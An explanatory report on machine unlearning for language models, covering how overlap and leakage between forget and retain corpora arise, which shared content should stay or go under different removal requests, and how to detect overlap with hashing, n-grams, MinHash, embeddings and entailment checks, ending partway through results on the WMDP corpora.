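# Overlap and leakage between forget and retain corpora in machine unlearning

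## Forget and retain corpora, and how the same content gets into both

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen data or knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Early work responded to privacy law. Someone who can have a record deleted from a database may also want its influence removed from a model trained on that database. Large language models, which learn to predict text from web-scale collections, have widened the demand. Publishers want copyrighted articles and books removed, and developers want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Retraining from scratch on cleaned data would meet all these demands, but it costs too much to repeat for each new request.

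The survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of particular data, which matters most for intellectual property, from removing a capability, which matters more for safety. For example, a takedown request concerns one publisher's text, even if its facts also appear elsewhere. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making a pathogen cares about removing the knowledge, whichever document it came from.

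Most methods briefly continue training the model on a forget corpus, which contains the text to remove, and a retain corpus, which protects what the model should keep. Developers need the retain corpus because ordinary training mixes every source into a single shared set of weights (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*). An update that makes one article less likely therefore also changes weights that thousands of other articles depend on. The amount of damage varies. *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), cites two earlier experiments with the simplest method. One made a model forget examples from a public archive of company emails with little harm, while the other tried the same on a set of toxic comments and significantly harmed the model's general usefulness.

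### The objective and the methods

The usual objective adds two parts together. In the notation of *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), slightly simplified, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\ell_r(x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget corpus and $D_r$ is the retain corpus. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model performs worse on the forget text, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as it performs better on the retain text. λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Some papers, including *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), define the forget loss as the model's ordinary prediction error on the forget text and maximise it, which is equivalent.

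Four methods recur in the experiments on overlap:

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Normal training adjusts the weights so that each next word of a text becomes more probable; gradient ascent adjusts them so that the words of the forget text become less probable. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey, describe it as unstable at scale and prone to damage unrelated abilities.
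- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget text as an answer that the model should rank low, and compares the model's probability for that text with the original model's. Once the probability has dropped well below the original, the loss flattens out and the push fades. Gradient ascent has no such brake.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another as it processes text. Its forget loss drives the activations on forget text towards a fixed random direction at an inflated size, so that later layers can make little of them, and its retain loss holds the activations on retain text close to the original model's. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it, and they had to set the retain weight anywhere from 350 to 1,600 depending on the model.
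- Task vectors skip the two-part objective. The developer trains a copy of the model further on the forget corpus, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts that difference from the original.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes two common choices for the retain loss. The first is the ordinary prediction loss, which continues to train the model on the retain text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which penalises the model when its next-word predictions on the retain text drift from those of a reference model, normally the original one.

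### The retraining standard

Researchers usually judge unlearning by the retraining standard, under which a successfully unlearned model should behave like one trained from the start without the forget corpus. In Lee and colleagues' version, the unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one on any measure and any text. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that demands the removal of one investigative article on a company's environmental violations. After unlearning, the model should not reproduce the article's distinctive passages or name the whistleblowers whom only that article identified, but it should still be able to explain environmental regulation, which it learned from many other sources.

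So a model can meet the standard and still know some of what is in the forget corpus. A retrained model still learns from all the remaining data and will tend to know whatever those data support. Sometimes it even gets facts right that they do not state. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles and separated the facts stated in several articles from those stated in only one. Some of the facts stated in only one article were what they call inferred facts, meaning that a model that had never seen the article still preferred the correct answer to plausible wrong ones. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the same effect on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. A model trained without the forget questions still produced target knowledge in a considerable portion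 of its answers. The paper attributes this to the similarity between forgotten and retained examples, which seems plausible for a set of author profiles that follow one pattern.

Formally, the retain set is all of the training data except the forget set. Few developers can train on that much data again, and some have no access to it, so in practice the retain corpus is a sample or a stand-in. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* lists this as a weakness of the whole approach, since the retain loss protects only what the sample happens to cover. This matters for overlap because a fact can easily be in the remaining training data but missing from the retain corpus. A model retrained without the forget set would learn that fact, but the retain loss would not restore it during unlearning.

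### Four grades of overlap

Overlap is content that appears in both corpora, whether or not the wording is the same. It comes in four grades, from the easiest to spot to the hardest to define.

Identical documents can end up in both corpora. For example, two newspapers print the same news agency report unchanged, and one newspaper's copy goes into the forget corpus while the other's goes into the retain corpus.

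*Near-duplicates* differ only by small edits, formatting or excerpting. For example, a second newspaper might run the same story with its own headline, without the last two paragraphs and with a spelling corrected. Curated data contain near-duplicates too. When Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, prepared a test from RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people, they found so many duplicated and rephrased questions among its forget questions that they filtered them out first. Those repeats were all in the forget set, but the same carelessness across the forget and retain sets produces overlap.

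Some overlap consists of restated facts, where the same fact appears in another document in different words. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), whose DUSK benchmark tests unlearning on such material, give the example of a newspaper that reports a 6.2 magnitude earthquake in Tokyo on Monday and a Wikipedia article that describes a strong tremor in the Japanese capital at the start of the week. They count location, magnitude and timing as common to both, although "strong" doesn't give the exact magnitude. Restatement often loses part of a fact in this way. *MUSE* contains restated facts by design. In one of its two settings, the forget corpus is the text of the Harry Potter novels and the retain corpus is material from a fan wiki about them.

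*Shared vocabulary or background.* The corpora share a subject, a setting or a set of words, but none of the facts to be removed. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), for example, the model should forget the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger but still answer what year Challenger first flew. Word matching makes this grade of overlap look like the others. *SHRED* (2026) describes a search of the WMDP forget texts for any longish keyword from the correct answers to the WMDP questions, which test hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. The search found a match for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the security ones, but many of the matches were coincidental and involved no shared knowledge.

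Stronger grades of overlap include the weaker ones. An identical copy also restates every fact and shares all the vocabulary, but two documents can share only vocabulary. Below, a shared fact is one that both corpora support, and a unique forget fact is one that only the forget corpus supports.

### Two directions of trouble

Overlap can cause harm in either corpus. If the forget corpus contains benign content, the forget loss removes that content along with the target. If the retain corpus contains material meant for removal, which is called leakage, the retain loss preserves the target or restores it. This happens with both common retain losses: the prediction loss trains the model on the leaked text as it would on any text, and the KL divergence loss trains it to match the original model, which had learned the target.

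Li and colleagues assembled specialist retain corpora of general biology papers and general computing material, but found that RMU worked better when the retain corpus was quite different in content from the forget corpus, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge". They instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but accuracy on its virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and on its computer security questions from 65% to 45%. Li and colleagues attributed this imprecision to Wikitext, which gives the method no guidance on where harmless virology ends. The forget papers must also have contained benign virology, and the effects of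 the two cannot be separated using these figures.

Forget and retain corpora often overlap because they come from the same source. Li and colleagues drew the biology papers for both from PubMed, a database of medical research, and the security passages for both from GitHub, using keywords to help sort them. A paper that describes a sensitive technique without using any listed term can pass into a retain corpus, and a harmless page that uses one of the terms can end up in a forget corpus. Random division can also put the same content in both. For its news setting, *MUSE* splits BBC articles at random into separate forget, retain and held-out sets. No article is in two sets, but two reports of the same event can end up in different ones.

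Mixed documents can also put the same content into both corpora. Developers generally assign whole documents to one corpus or the other, but documents are rarely about one subject. A report on a crime might include the town's population, and a paper on a dangerous toxin might explain how nerves signal to muscles. Some items don't clearly belong in either corpus. Hu and colleagues ask how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should respond when asked whether Botox suits migraine patients, since botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon.

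Quotation and reposting can also put the same content in both corpora. Blogs paste paragraphs from news stories, forums copy book passages, and reviews retell plots. Liu and colleagues note that one well-known attempt to remove Harry Potter from a model aimed to stop it from generating such content whether it had learned it from the books, blog posts or news articles. If a developer puts only the books in the forget corpus and fills the retain corpus from the open web, the retain corpus will probably include some of the other material.

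Hu and colleagues found that the forget and retain sets in common benchmarks differ greatly in content, which makes unlearning look more successful than it is. For example, the retain questions in their version of a Harry Potter test are about other fiction, including one about the name of a bear king's realm in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*.

### A running example

The following case is invented, and later sections use it for their calculations. A regional publisher, the *Ostrel Courier*, asks a developer to remove its 1,000 articles on the collapse of the Ostrel Bridge from a language model. Those articles are the forget corpus. The developer uses 5,000 other news documents as the retain corpus.

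Twenty of the *Courier*'s 1,000 articles have an identical copy in the retain corpus, because another site ran them unchanged. Eighty more have a near-duplicate there. In all, 300 articles contain at least one fact that also appears in the retain corpus, including these 100, since a copy repeats the article's facts.

| Closest link to the retain corpus | Forget documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
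| Identical copy | 20 | A report that another site ran unchanged |
| Near-duplicate | 80 | The same report with a new headline and a shorter ending |
| Restated fact only | 200 | The death toll, which a rival paper gives in its own words |
| Vocabulary or background at most | 700 | Talk of bridges, rivers and inspections, with no fact in common |

The date of the collapse and the number of dead are shared facts because every news outlet reported them. The name of the inspector who approved the failed bearings is a unique forget fact because only the *Courier* published it.

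The overlap makes up a different share of each corpus. If each copied article has only one copy, the copies and near-copies make up 10% of the forget corpus and 2% of the retain corpus.

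## Deciding whether shared content should stay or go

Overlap between the forget and retain corpora is not always a fault, because whether shared content should stay depends on why someone asked for the removal. Both the *Courier* and a rival paper reported how many people died at the Ostrel Bridge. If the *Courier* wants its articles out of the model, the model can still know the death toll, since the *Courier* has no claim on a number that every outlet printed. A bereaved family that wants a relative's medical history out of the model will want it removed from the rival's articles too. A publisher that objects only to the model reciting its articles word for word loses nothing if the model still knows the facts in them.

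### Deleting a source

The retraining standard suits requests to delete a source well, because such requests concern particular documents. Under this standard, the model must keep shared facts, such as the death toll, and lose facts found only in the forget corpus, such as the inspector's name. Jeung and colleagues build DUSK on the same rule. The model must also lose the article's wording, even in sentences that state shared facts.

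Copies are harder to decide. Another site reposted twenty of the *Courier*'s articles unchanged, so a model retrained without the *Courier* would still learn their text. Read literally, the standard would then let the unlearned model keep it. Whether it should depends on whether the removal request covers the reposts. The *Courier* wrote the articles, so its request presumably does, and the developer should move the reposts from the retain corpus to the forget corpus. But if one of the articles was a news agency's report that several papers had licensed, those papers may keep it and a retrained model would learn it from them, so the developer should instead remove it from the forget corpus.

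The developer needs to know who has rights in a duplicated text, and can't learn this by comparing the two copies. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deletion laws tend to have a concrete scope, such as the data attached to one user account, but developers rarely organise training data by where it came from.

### Removing dangerous or private knowledge

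Sometimes the goal is to remove a fact, whichever document states it. Suppose the *Courier* printed the inspector's home address and a forum thread in the retain corpus repeats it. Retraining without the *Courier* would leave the address in the model and so fail to protect the inspector. The thread is therefore leakage, as is any other copy or paraphrase of the address in the retain corpus. Similarly, if the target is knowledge of how to make a pathogen, a retained blog post that summarises one of the steps is leakage.

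Bogen and colleagues point out that a person may object only that a company used their data without consent. Removing the person's record may then be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them from data that other people agreed to share. Someone who wants nobody to find an old story about them is asking for more. In a 2019 case about that kind of request, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google should hide certain links from people searching in member states but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. A developer who receives a "right to be forgotten" request should therefore find out which of the two the person wants. Shared content such as a forum thread stays in the retain corpus if the person objects only to the lack of consent, and leaves it if they want the story to be unfindable.

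### Stopping verbatim reproduction

Copyright protects a text's expression but not the facts in it, so a publisher may ask only that the model stop reproducing its text. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoTaEval, a benchmark built around this request. The paper gives the example of a news article mentioning that Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States. The model should not recite the article, but it may state the fact. The paper cites *Feist*, the 1991 US Supreme Court decision on facts and copyright.

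CoTaEval uses CNN articles and book chapters. To imitate memorisation, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on the texts that the models should not reproduce. They then prompted each model with the opening of a passage to see whether it would continue in the original words, and tested its remaining knowledge by asking questions about the articles and requesting summaries of the chapters. The four unlearning methods they tried reduced copying but significantly damaged the model's knowledge of facts from the same texts. No method they tested did well on every measure.

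That damage comes partly from pursuing the wrong goal. Wei and colleagues observe that unlearning aims at a model that never saw the text, and such a model would also lack any fact that only the text contained. A request that covers only verbatim copying should leave even the inspector's name intact. MemFree, one of the alternatives they compare, fits that request more closely. At each step it checks whether the model's next word would complete a sequence that occurs in the protected text, and if so it uses the model's next most likely word instead. This allows paraphrases and the facts they contain. But MemFree still let some copying through, and because it only filters output, it leaves the text in the weights.

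### Which corpus to clean

The table gives the corpus from which a developer should remove each kind of shared item.

| Overlap | Delete a source | Remove dangerous or private knowledge | Stop verbatim reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | Retain corpus if the request reaches the copy, otherwise forget corpus | Retain corpus | Retain corpus |
| Near-duplicate | As for an identical copy | Retain corpus | Retain corpus, or at least the matching passages |
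| Restated fact | Neither | Retain corpus | Neither |
| Vocabulary or background | Neither | Forget corpus, where a harmless passage can be cut out | Neither |

"Neither" means that the developer leaves the rival's report in the retain corpus to protect the death toll while the forget loss works on the *Courier*'s wording. The two losses then conflict on that fact, which makes training harder. The developer can avoid this conflict when the forget corpus consists of questions and answers instead of articles. A bare question about the death toll contains no wording worth removing, so it should come out of the forget corpus.

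In the Ostrel case, if each copied article has one copy and the *Courier*'s request covers all the copies, 100 documents leave the retain corpus. The rival reports that share facts with the other 200 articles stay. If the target were instead a fact that those reports repeat, they would have to be removed too.

### The retraining standard and its limits

The standard has several advantages. Since nobody can find and delete a single article in a model's weights, the developer leaves it out of the training data, so it cannot influence the weights directly. The developer also does not have to rule on each fact, because the remaining data determine what the model should know. Other contributors to the training data are protected too, since one publisher's request cannot remove what another publisher reported.

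Bogen and colleagues nonetheless put the field's usual name for it, the "gold standard", in quotation marks. Their main objection is that leaving documents out of training does not guarantee anything about what the model will produce. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed images. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs, some apparently taken at Disney theme parks, and the model can generate images that look like Mickey Mouse. In this report's terms, the personal photographs are restatements in the retained data.

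The objection is strongest for hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that a person could derive formulas for toxic molecules from what a high-school chemistry course teaches. Even if a developer widened the forget corpus to every document that states such a formula, a model retrained without those documents might still work one out. Widening it to all of chemistry would remove a great deal of legitimate knowledge. A user can also put the missing information into the prompt and ask the model to reason about it.

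They also argue that the retraining standard only moves the hard decision earlier. Before retraining a model without Spider-Man, someone has to decide whether the forget set includes Halloween photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. A narrow forget set leaves the character in the model, while a broad one also removes other superheroes.

Overlap also undermines retraining as evidence. A company facing a copyright claim might retrain without the plaintiff's work, show that the new model still produces something similar, and argue that the work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or derivatives of the work may remain in the training data. If the new model doesn't produce something similar, that is also weak evidence that the work was the cause, since two models trained on the same data can give noticeably different outputs because of chance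 variation in training.

How much of this matters depends on the request. If the request is to delete a source, a model that learns the death toll from a rival paper is behaving as it should. If the request is to remove hazardous knowledge, the objection seems decisive. Behaving like the retrained model then doesn't prove the model is safe, and the developer has to test whether it still has the dangerous knowledge, wherever that came from. Bogen and colleagues think that in many cases people care mostly about outputs, and that filters around the model may serve them better than unlearning. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on filters, because whoever downloads the model decides whether to run them.

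### Drawing the line from law

In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) introduced KnowUnDo, a benchmark that sorts what a model knows about a person or a book into knowledge to remove and knowledge to keep. They took the sorting rules from US copyright law, California's consumer privacy act and the EU's data protection regulation. Under these rules, for example, a model should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still know her best-known work.

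The privacy data covers 60 invented authors; TOFU also uses invented authors. An author's name, genre, birth details and awards stay, while the author's parents, email and address go. The copyright data covers 30 well-known books. Requests to revise or extend a book are marked for removal because US law reserves derivative works to the copyright owner. Reviews, recommendations and basic information about the book stay because they are likely fair use, and so does anything whose copyright has expired.

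KnowUnDo's rules ignore how many sources state a fact, so they can disagree with the retraining standard in either direction. An encyclopedia may well name a famous author's parents, in which case a retrained model would know them, but KnowUnDo would still have the model forget them. If only one deleted document mentions an award, a retrained model would not know about it, but KnowUnDo would have the model keep it.

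Tian and colleagues found that existing methods could not remove private content while keeping the related content that should stay. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, gradient ascent made the model fail on 96.6% of the private questions, but it then answered only 2.5% of the questions it should have kept. Adding a retain loss, which is ordinary training on questions like those to be kept, raised the share of kept questions answered to 66.0%, while the model still failed on 90.4% of the private questions. When they used unrelated text for the retain loss instead, the model answered only 2.4% of the kept questions. So a retain corpus has to be similar to the forget corpus to protect content close to the target, but text that similar is also the most likely to contain leakage.

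Tian and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell the two kinds of question apart. This classifier did better at first, recognising 83.6% of the private questions and 96.3% of the others. But when they put a stock sentence about being a helpful assistant in front of each question, it recognised only 51.3% of the private ones. The classifier had presumably learned something about the form of the questions as well as the distinction itself.

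The line is harder to draw for copyright, because a model needs to know a novel's plot and characters to review it well, and that is most of what it needs to write an unauthorised sequel. The two uses differ in what someone does with that knowledge, so dividing the training text cannot separate them. Bogen and colleagues argue that none of the unlearning methods they describe can tell fair use from infringement, and that courts also struggle to. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a few laws and that their categories are incomplete.

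Later work has mostly replaced legal categories with source counts. Jeung and colleagues place their rule between CoTaEval's, which removes only the wording, and MUSE's, which removes both the wording and the knowledge behind it. Source counts are easier to check than legal categories, but they suit only requests to delete a source.

### Botox and botulinum toxin

Hu and colleagues leave open how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer their question about treating migraines with botulinum toxin (Botox).

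If the developer were deleting a set of papers on the toxin, the model should still answer the migraine question normally, since other medical texts describe the treatment. A verbatim request would not affect the answer. Only the hazard request causes difficulty, mainly when the developer names the target by topic. If the target is "botulinum toxin", a medical leaflet in the retain corpus counts as leakage and the model loses the migraine answer. If the target is how to produce, purify or spread the toxin, the leaflet is harmless, and the developer should keep it and remove similar clinical passages from the forget corpus.

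I expect most people would accept that answer for migraines, but other questions about the same drug are harder. The toxin's effect on nerves explains both the treatment and the poisoning. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and lacks one detail that is harmless on its own. A rule that sorts facts one at a time will miss that case, and a rule strict enough to catch it would also remove ordinary pharmacology.

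The choice of target also changes what a test result means. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that if questions in a retain test correlate with the material to be removed, successful unlearning should lower the score on them. The developer should therefore decide before training starts whether to remove knowledge about Botox, because that determines whether a wrong answer about it counts as damage or success.

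### What the forget corpus cannot settle

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that the trained model and the forget corpus are sometimes not enough to determine what should survive unlearning. They use the term forget-only unlearning for methods that receive only these two inputs and no retained data, such as gradient ascent without a retain loss.

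In one of their constructions, a learner receives numbers labelled "low" or "high" and returns a cut-off halfway between the largest low number and the smallest high one.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Low numbers | −10 | −10 |
| High numbers | −9, −9 | −9, 10 |
| Cut-off after training | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Cut-off after deleting one −9 and retraining | −9.5 | 0 |

Of the two datasets, only A contains a second copy of the deleted number. The trained models and the deletion requests are identical, so a forget-only method receives the same inputs in both cases and must return the same answer. The correct answers differ by 9.5, so that answer is wrong by at least 4.75 for one of the datasets.

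Letting the method answer at random doesn't rescue it. Suppose N datasets lead to the same trained model, and their retrained models fall in N separate regions. The method has one distribution of answers for all of them. If that distribution must stay within a tolerance ε of each retrained model, measured by a standard distance between distributions, it has to give each region a probability of at least about $e^{-\varepsilon}$. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so, leaving aside a small correction for answers that miss their region,

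$$N e^{-\varepsilon} \le 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \ge \ln N$$

The more datasets a trained model is compatible with, the looser the guarantee has to be. Radić and colleagues show that for the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, no fixed tolerance works for every dataset if the method must also keep the model useful.

The Ostrel case is similar. One developer trained on the *Courier* and the rival paper, and another trained on the *Courier* alone. Both models can give the death toll. After unlearning the *Courier*'s articles, the first model should keep the number and the second should lose it, even though the articles are the same in both cases. Two real language models would not be identical, since the one with more sources would probably be more confident in the number, but the proof also covers models that are only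 close to identical, with a weaker bound.

The result does not rule out forget-only unlearning for every learner, since a model that stored its whole training set could look up what remains. But Radić and colleagues show that the storage needed can be large. A simple learner that keeps only one boundary point would have to store on the order of m times as much information to support later deletions of up to m examples. They have not applied their bounds to modern architectures, and they leave open whether the memorisation already seen in large models could supply the missing information.

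A retain corpus can supply evidence that another source reported a fact, but only for the facts it covers. For any other fact, the developer has to check whether another source in the rest of the training data, or in a stand-in for that data, reported it.

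## Finding and measuring the overlap

To find what the *Courier*'s articles share with other sources, a developer needs to run two searches. One compares the 1,000 forget articles with the 5,000 documents in the retain corpus, to find leakage and to see which shared facts the retain loss will protect. The other covers the rest of the training data, or a stand-in for it, to find shared facts that the retain corpus misses. The first search is small enough for almost any method, but the second can cover trillions of words, which is practical only with methods that need less compute.

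### Identical copies and copied passages

Hashing takes very little computing, the least of any method, and only one pass through the data. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and identical texts always produce the same one. The developer puts each document in lower case, strips out punctuation and extra spaces, hashes the result, and looks for fingerprints that occur in both corpora. In the Ostrel case this would find the twenty reposted articles but miss all eighty near-duplicates, since a single changed word produces an unrelated fingerprint. Hashing each paragraph separately would recover many of them, because a site that wrote a new headline and cut the ending left the paragraphs in between unchanged. Stock paragraphs, such as a line asking readers to subscribe, would then match too, so the developer has to ignore paragraphs below some length.

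N-gram overlap finds copied passages of any length, wherever a paragraph begins or ends. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For a retain document $x$ of $k$ words and a forget corpus $D_f$, the score is

$$O_n(x, D_f) = \frac{1}{k-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-n+1}\mathbf{1}\big[x_{i:i+n-1}\ \text{occurs in}\ D_f\big]$$

Here $x_{i:i+n-1}$ is the run of n words that starts at word i, and the bracket equals 1 if that run occurs anywhere in the forget corpus and 0 otherwise. The result depends heavily on n. With n = 1, the score mostly counts words like "the" and "of", so almost any two English texts look related. With n = 20, a match nearly always means copying, but one changed word breaks up to twenty runs, so the score can miss a lightly edited passage.

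The score also depends on which text the developer starts from. Suppose a blog post of 2,000 words quotes 200 words of a 1,000-word *Courier* article. About 10% of the post's n-grams occur in the article, while about 20% of the article's occur in the post. A developer using a 50% cut-off would miss the quotation either way, so the length of the longest matching run is worth recording as well as the share. Both measures require indexing every n-gram in one corpus and looking up every n-gram in the other, which is easy for a few thousand documents but needs specialised software for a web crawl.

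### Near-duplicates at scale

MinHash looks for pairs of documents that are similar as wholes. It starts from the Jaccard similarity, which for two documents with sets of n-grams A and B is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Computing s for every pair is possible for the five million pairs in the Ostrel case, but not for billions of documents. MinHash estimates s from short signatures. It uses a random hash function to assign a number to each n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest. Every n-gram in two documents' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and both documents keep that number only if they both contain the n-gram, so their smallest numbers match with probability s. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions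 where two signatures match estimates s.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing every pair of signatures. It cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and treats two documents as a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability $s^r$, so all b bands fail to agree with probability $(1-s^r)^b$, and

$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

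With b = 20 and r = 5, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 match with probability 0.9996. At 0.5 the probability is about 0.47, and at 0.3 it is about 0.05. The probability rises fastest near a similarity of $(1/b)^{1/r}$, here about 0.55, and the developer can move that point by changing b and r.

Two articles with a similarity of 0.5 may differ only by fairly light editing. An article of 500 words contains 496 five-word runs, and changing one word alters five of them if no other change is nearby. The table shows how similarity falls as more words are changed.

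| Words changed, out of 500 | Jaccard similarity | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Changing 8% of the words therefore hides the copy three times out of four. Shorter n-grams would catch more altered copies but also produce more accidental matches.

MinHash also often misses excerpts. If a site reprints the first 40% of an article, the n-gram score of the excerpt against the article is 100%, but their similarity is about 0.4 and the probability of a match is about 0.19. MinHash suits a first pass over a very large collection because it stores a hundred numbers per document and compares only documents that share a band. The developer should then compute the n-gram overlap of each candidate pair, which also removes MinHash's false matches at low similarity.

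### Restated facts

None of these methods can detect the same fact stated in different words. Jeung and colleagues explain DUSK with two sentences about an earthquake, one from a newspaper and one from Wikipedia, that have only one word in common. Their n-gram overlap and Jaccard similarity are therefore zero for every n above 1, and MinHash on those n-grams will not match them for any choice of b and r.

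Embeddings can. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the developer compares two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A good embedding model should place the two earthquake sentences close together, but it should also place them close to a report of a different earthquake in Tokyo, or to one that gives the wrong day, because all of these are about the same kind of event. High similarity shows that two passages share a subject, not that they make the same claim, so a threshold low enough to include most restated facts will also include many passages that share only vocabulary or background.

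A 2,000-word history of the region that mentions the Ostrel death toll once will have an embedding that mostly reflects its other content, so the developer has to split documents into passages of a few sentences before embedding them. Embedding and comparing the passages takes one neural network run per passage plus a nearest-neighbour search. This is far more computation than hashing, but still manageable for a forget corpus and a retain corpus.

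The most demanding method is to ask a model whether one passage supports a claim in another. The model can be an entailment model, which is a classifier trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, or a general language model given instructions. In the earthquake example, the answer depends on the direction. The newspaper sentence supports the Wikipedia sentence, given that Tokyo is Japan's capital, that the week starts on Monday and that seismologists classify magnitudes from 6.0 to 6.9 as strong. The Wikipedia sentence doesn't support the newspaper sentence, because it omits the magnitude.

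So even this fact is only partly shared. A judge that returns a single verdict for the whole sentence will mislabel either the magnitude as shared or the place and day as unique. Breaking each forget document into separate claims and judging each one works better. HANKER, a tool for auditing unlearned models, also matches extracted facts.

Judging each claim separately multiplies the number of judgements. If each of the 1,000 *Courier* articles contains ten claims and the developer checks each claim against its twenty nearest passages in the retain corpus, the check requires 200,000 judgements. Checking every claim against every retain document would require fifty million. The developer therefore uses the embedding search to choose which passages to judge, and the check misses any restatement ranked below twentieth.

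The judge may report that a passage states a detail about a famous event when the detail actually comes from the judge's prior knowledge, so the developer should check a sample of verdicts by hand. Pairwise judging also misses facts that follow only from several documents together. Suppose one retained report says that the inspector for the northern district approved the bearings, and a staff directory in the retain corpus names that inspector. Neither document alone supports the *Courier*'s claim, but a model trained on both could work out the name.

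### How WMDP separated its corpora

For the biology part of WMDP, Li and colleagues built the forget corpus from the papers they had used to write the benchmark's questions. They filled the retain corpus with papers from across general biology, left out every forget paper, and used keywords to exclude papers on the benchmark's topics, such as "bioterrorism" and "reverse genetics". Leaving out the forget papers removes identical copies, and the keywords catch only papers that use the expected terms.

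For computer security, they searched GitHub with two lists of terms. The forget list included "binary exploitation" and "firewall bypass", but also "dynamic analysis", which means examining a program while it runs, and "JTAG", a standard interface for testing circuit boards. The retain list was much shorter and used general terms such as "operating systems" and "systems programming". They then had Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, rate each forget passage from 0 to 10 for how much it would help someone carry out an attack, and kept those that scored 9 or more. A hacking textbook that gave no usable steps was supposed to score low.

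This method uses a language model to judge how hazardous each passage is, one at a time, but it never compares the two corpora. Li and colleagues don't describe rating the retain passages this way, so a GitHub page on operating systems containing a walkthrough of a memory exploit could have entered the retain corpus unchecked.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, later sampled 1,000 documents from each corpus and computed the overlap in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

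| Corpora | Single tokens | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Computer security | 27.5% | 12.3% |

They call this a high degree of overlap, but the figures are hard to read that way. They give no comparable figure for Wikitext, so nobody can tell whether 5.5% is more than two unrelated collections of English would share. Their formula also differs from the one above in an important way. It scores a retain document against each forget document separately and averages the results:

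$$\frac{1}{|D_f|}\,\frac{1}{k-n+1}\sum_{x_f \in D_f}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k-n+1}\mathbf{1}\big[x_{i:i+n-1}\ \text{occurs in}\ x_f\big]$$

Averaging hides copies. If a retain document is identical to one of the 1,000 sampled forget documents and shares 5.5% of its token pairs with each of the others, its score is (1 + 999 × 0.055) / 1,000, or about 5.6%, compared with 5.5% without the copy. Sampling also hides copies. If each corpus held 10,000 documents, both documents in a copied pair would be sampled only 1% of the time. The measurement describes how similar the two corpora are in vocabulary and phrasing, but it provides almost no information about leakage.

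Dang and colleagues also tried the specialist retain corpora in training, using Adaptive RMU, their own variant of RMU. The original method pushes the activations on forget text to a fixed size, which turned out to be too small in a model's later layers, where the activations are already larger. Adaptive RMU sets the target to a multiple of the activations' own size, five times in these runs. They ran it on Zephyr-7B at every layer from the 3rd to the 31st, with the settings they had used for Wikitext.

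| Retain corpus and layer | Hazardous biology | Hazardous security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| Wikitext, layer 7 | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |
| Specialist corpora, layer 7 | 62.6% | 33.3% | 57.6% |
| Specialist corpora, layer 6 | 28.1% | 24.6% | 30.1% |
| Specialist corpora, layer 10 | 29.6% | 25.1% | 29.3% |

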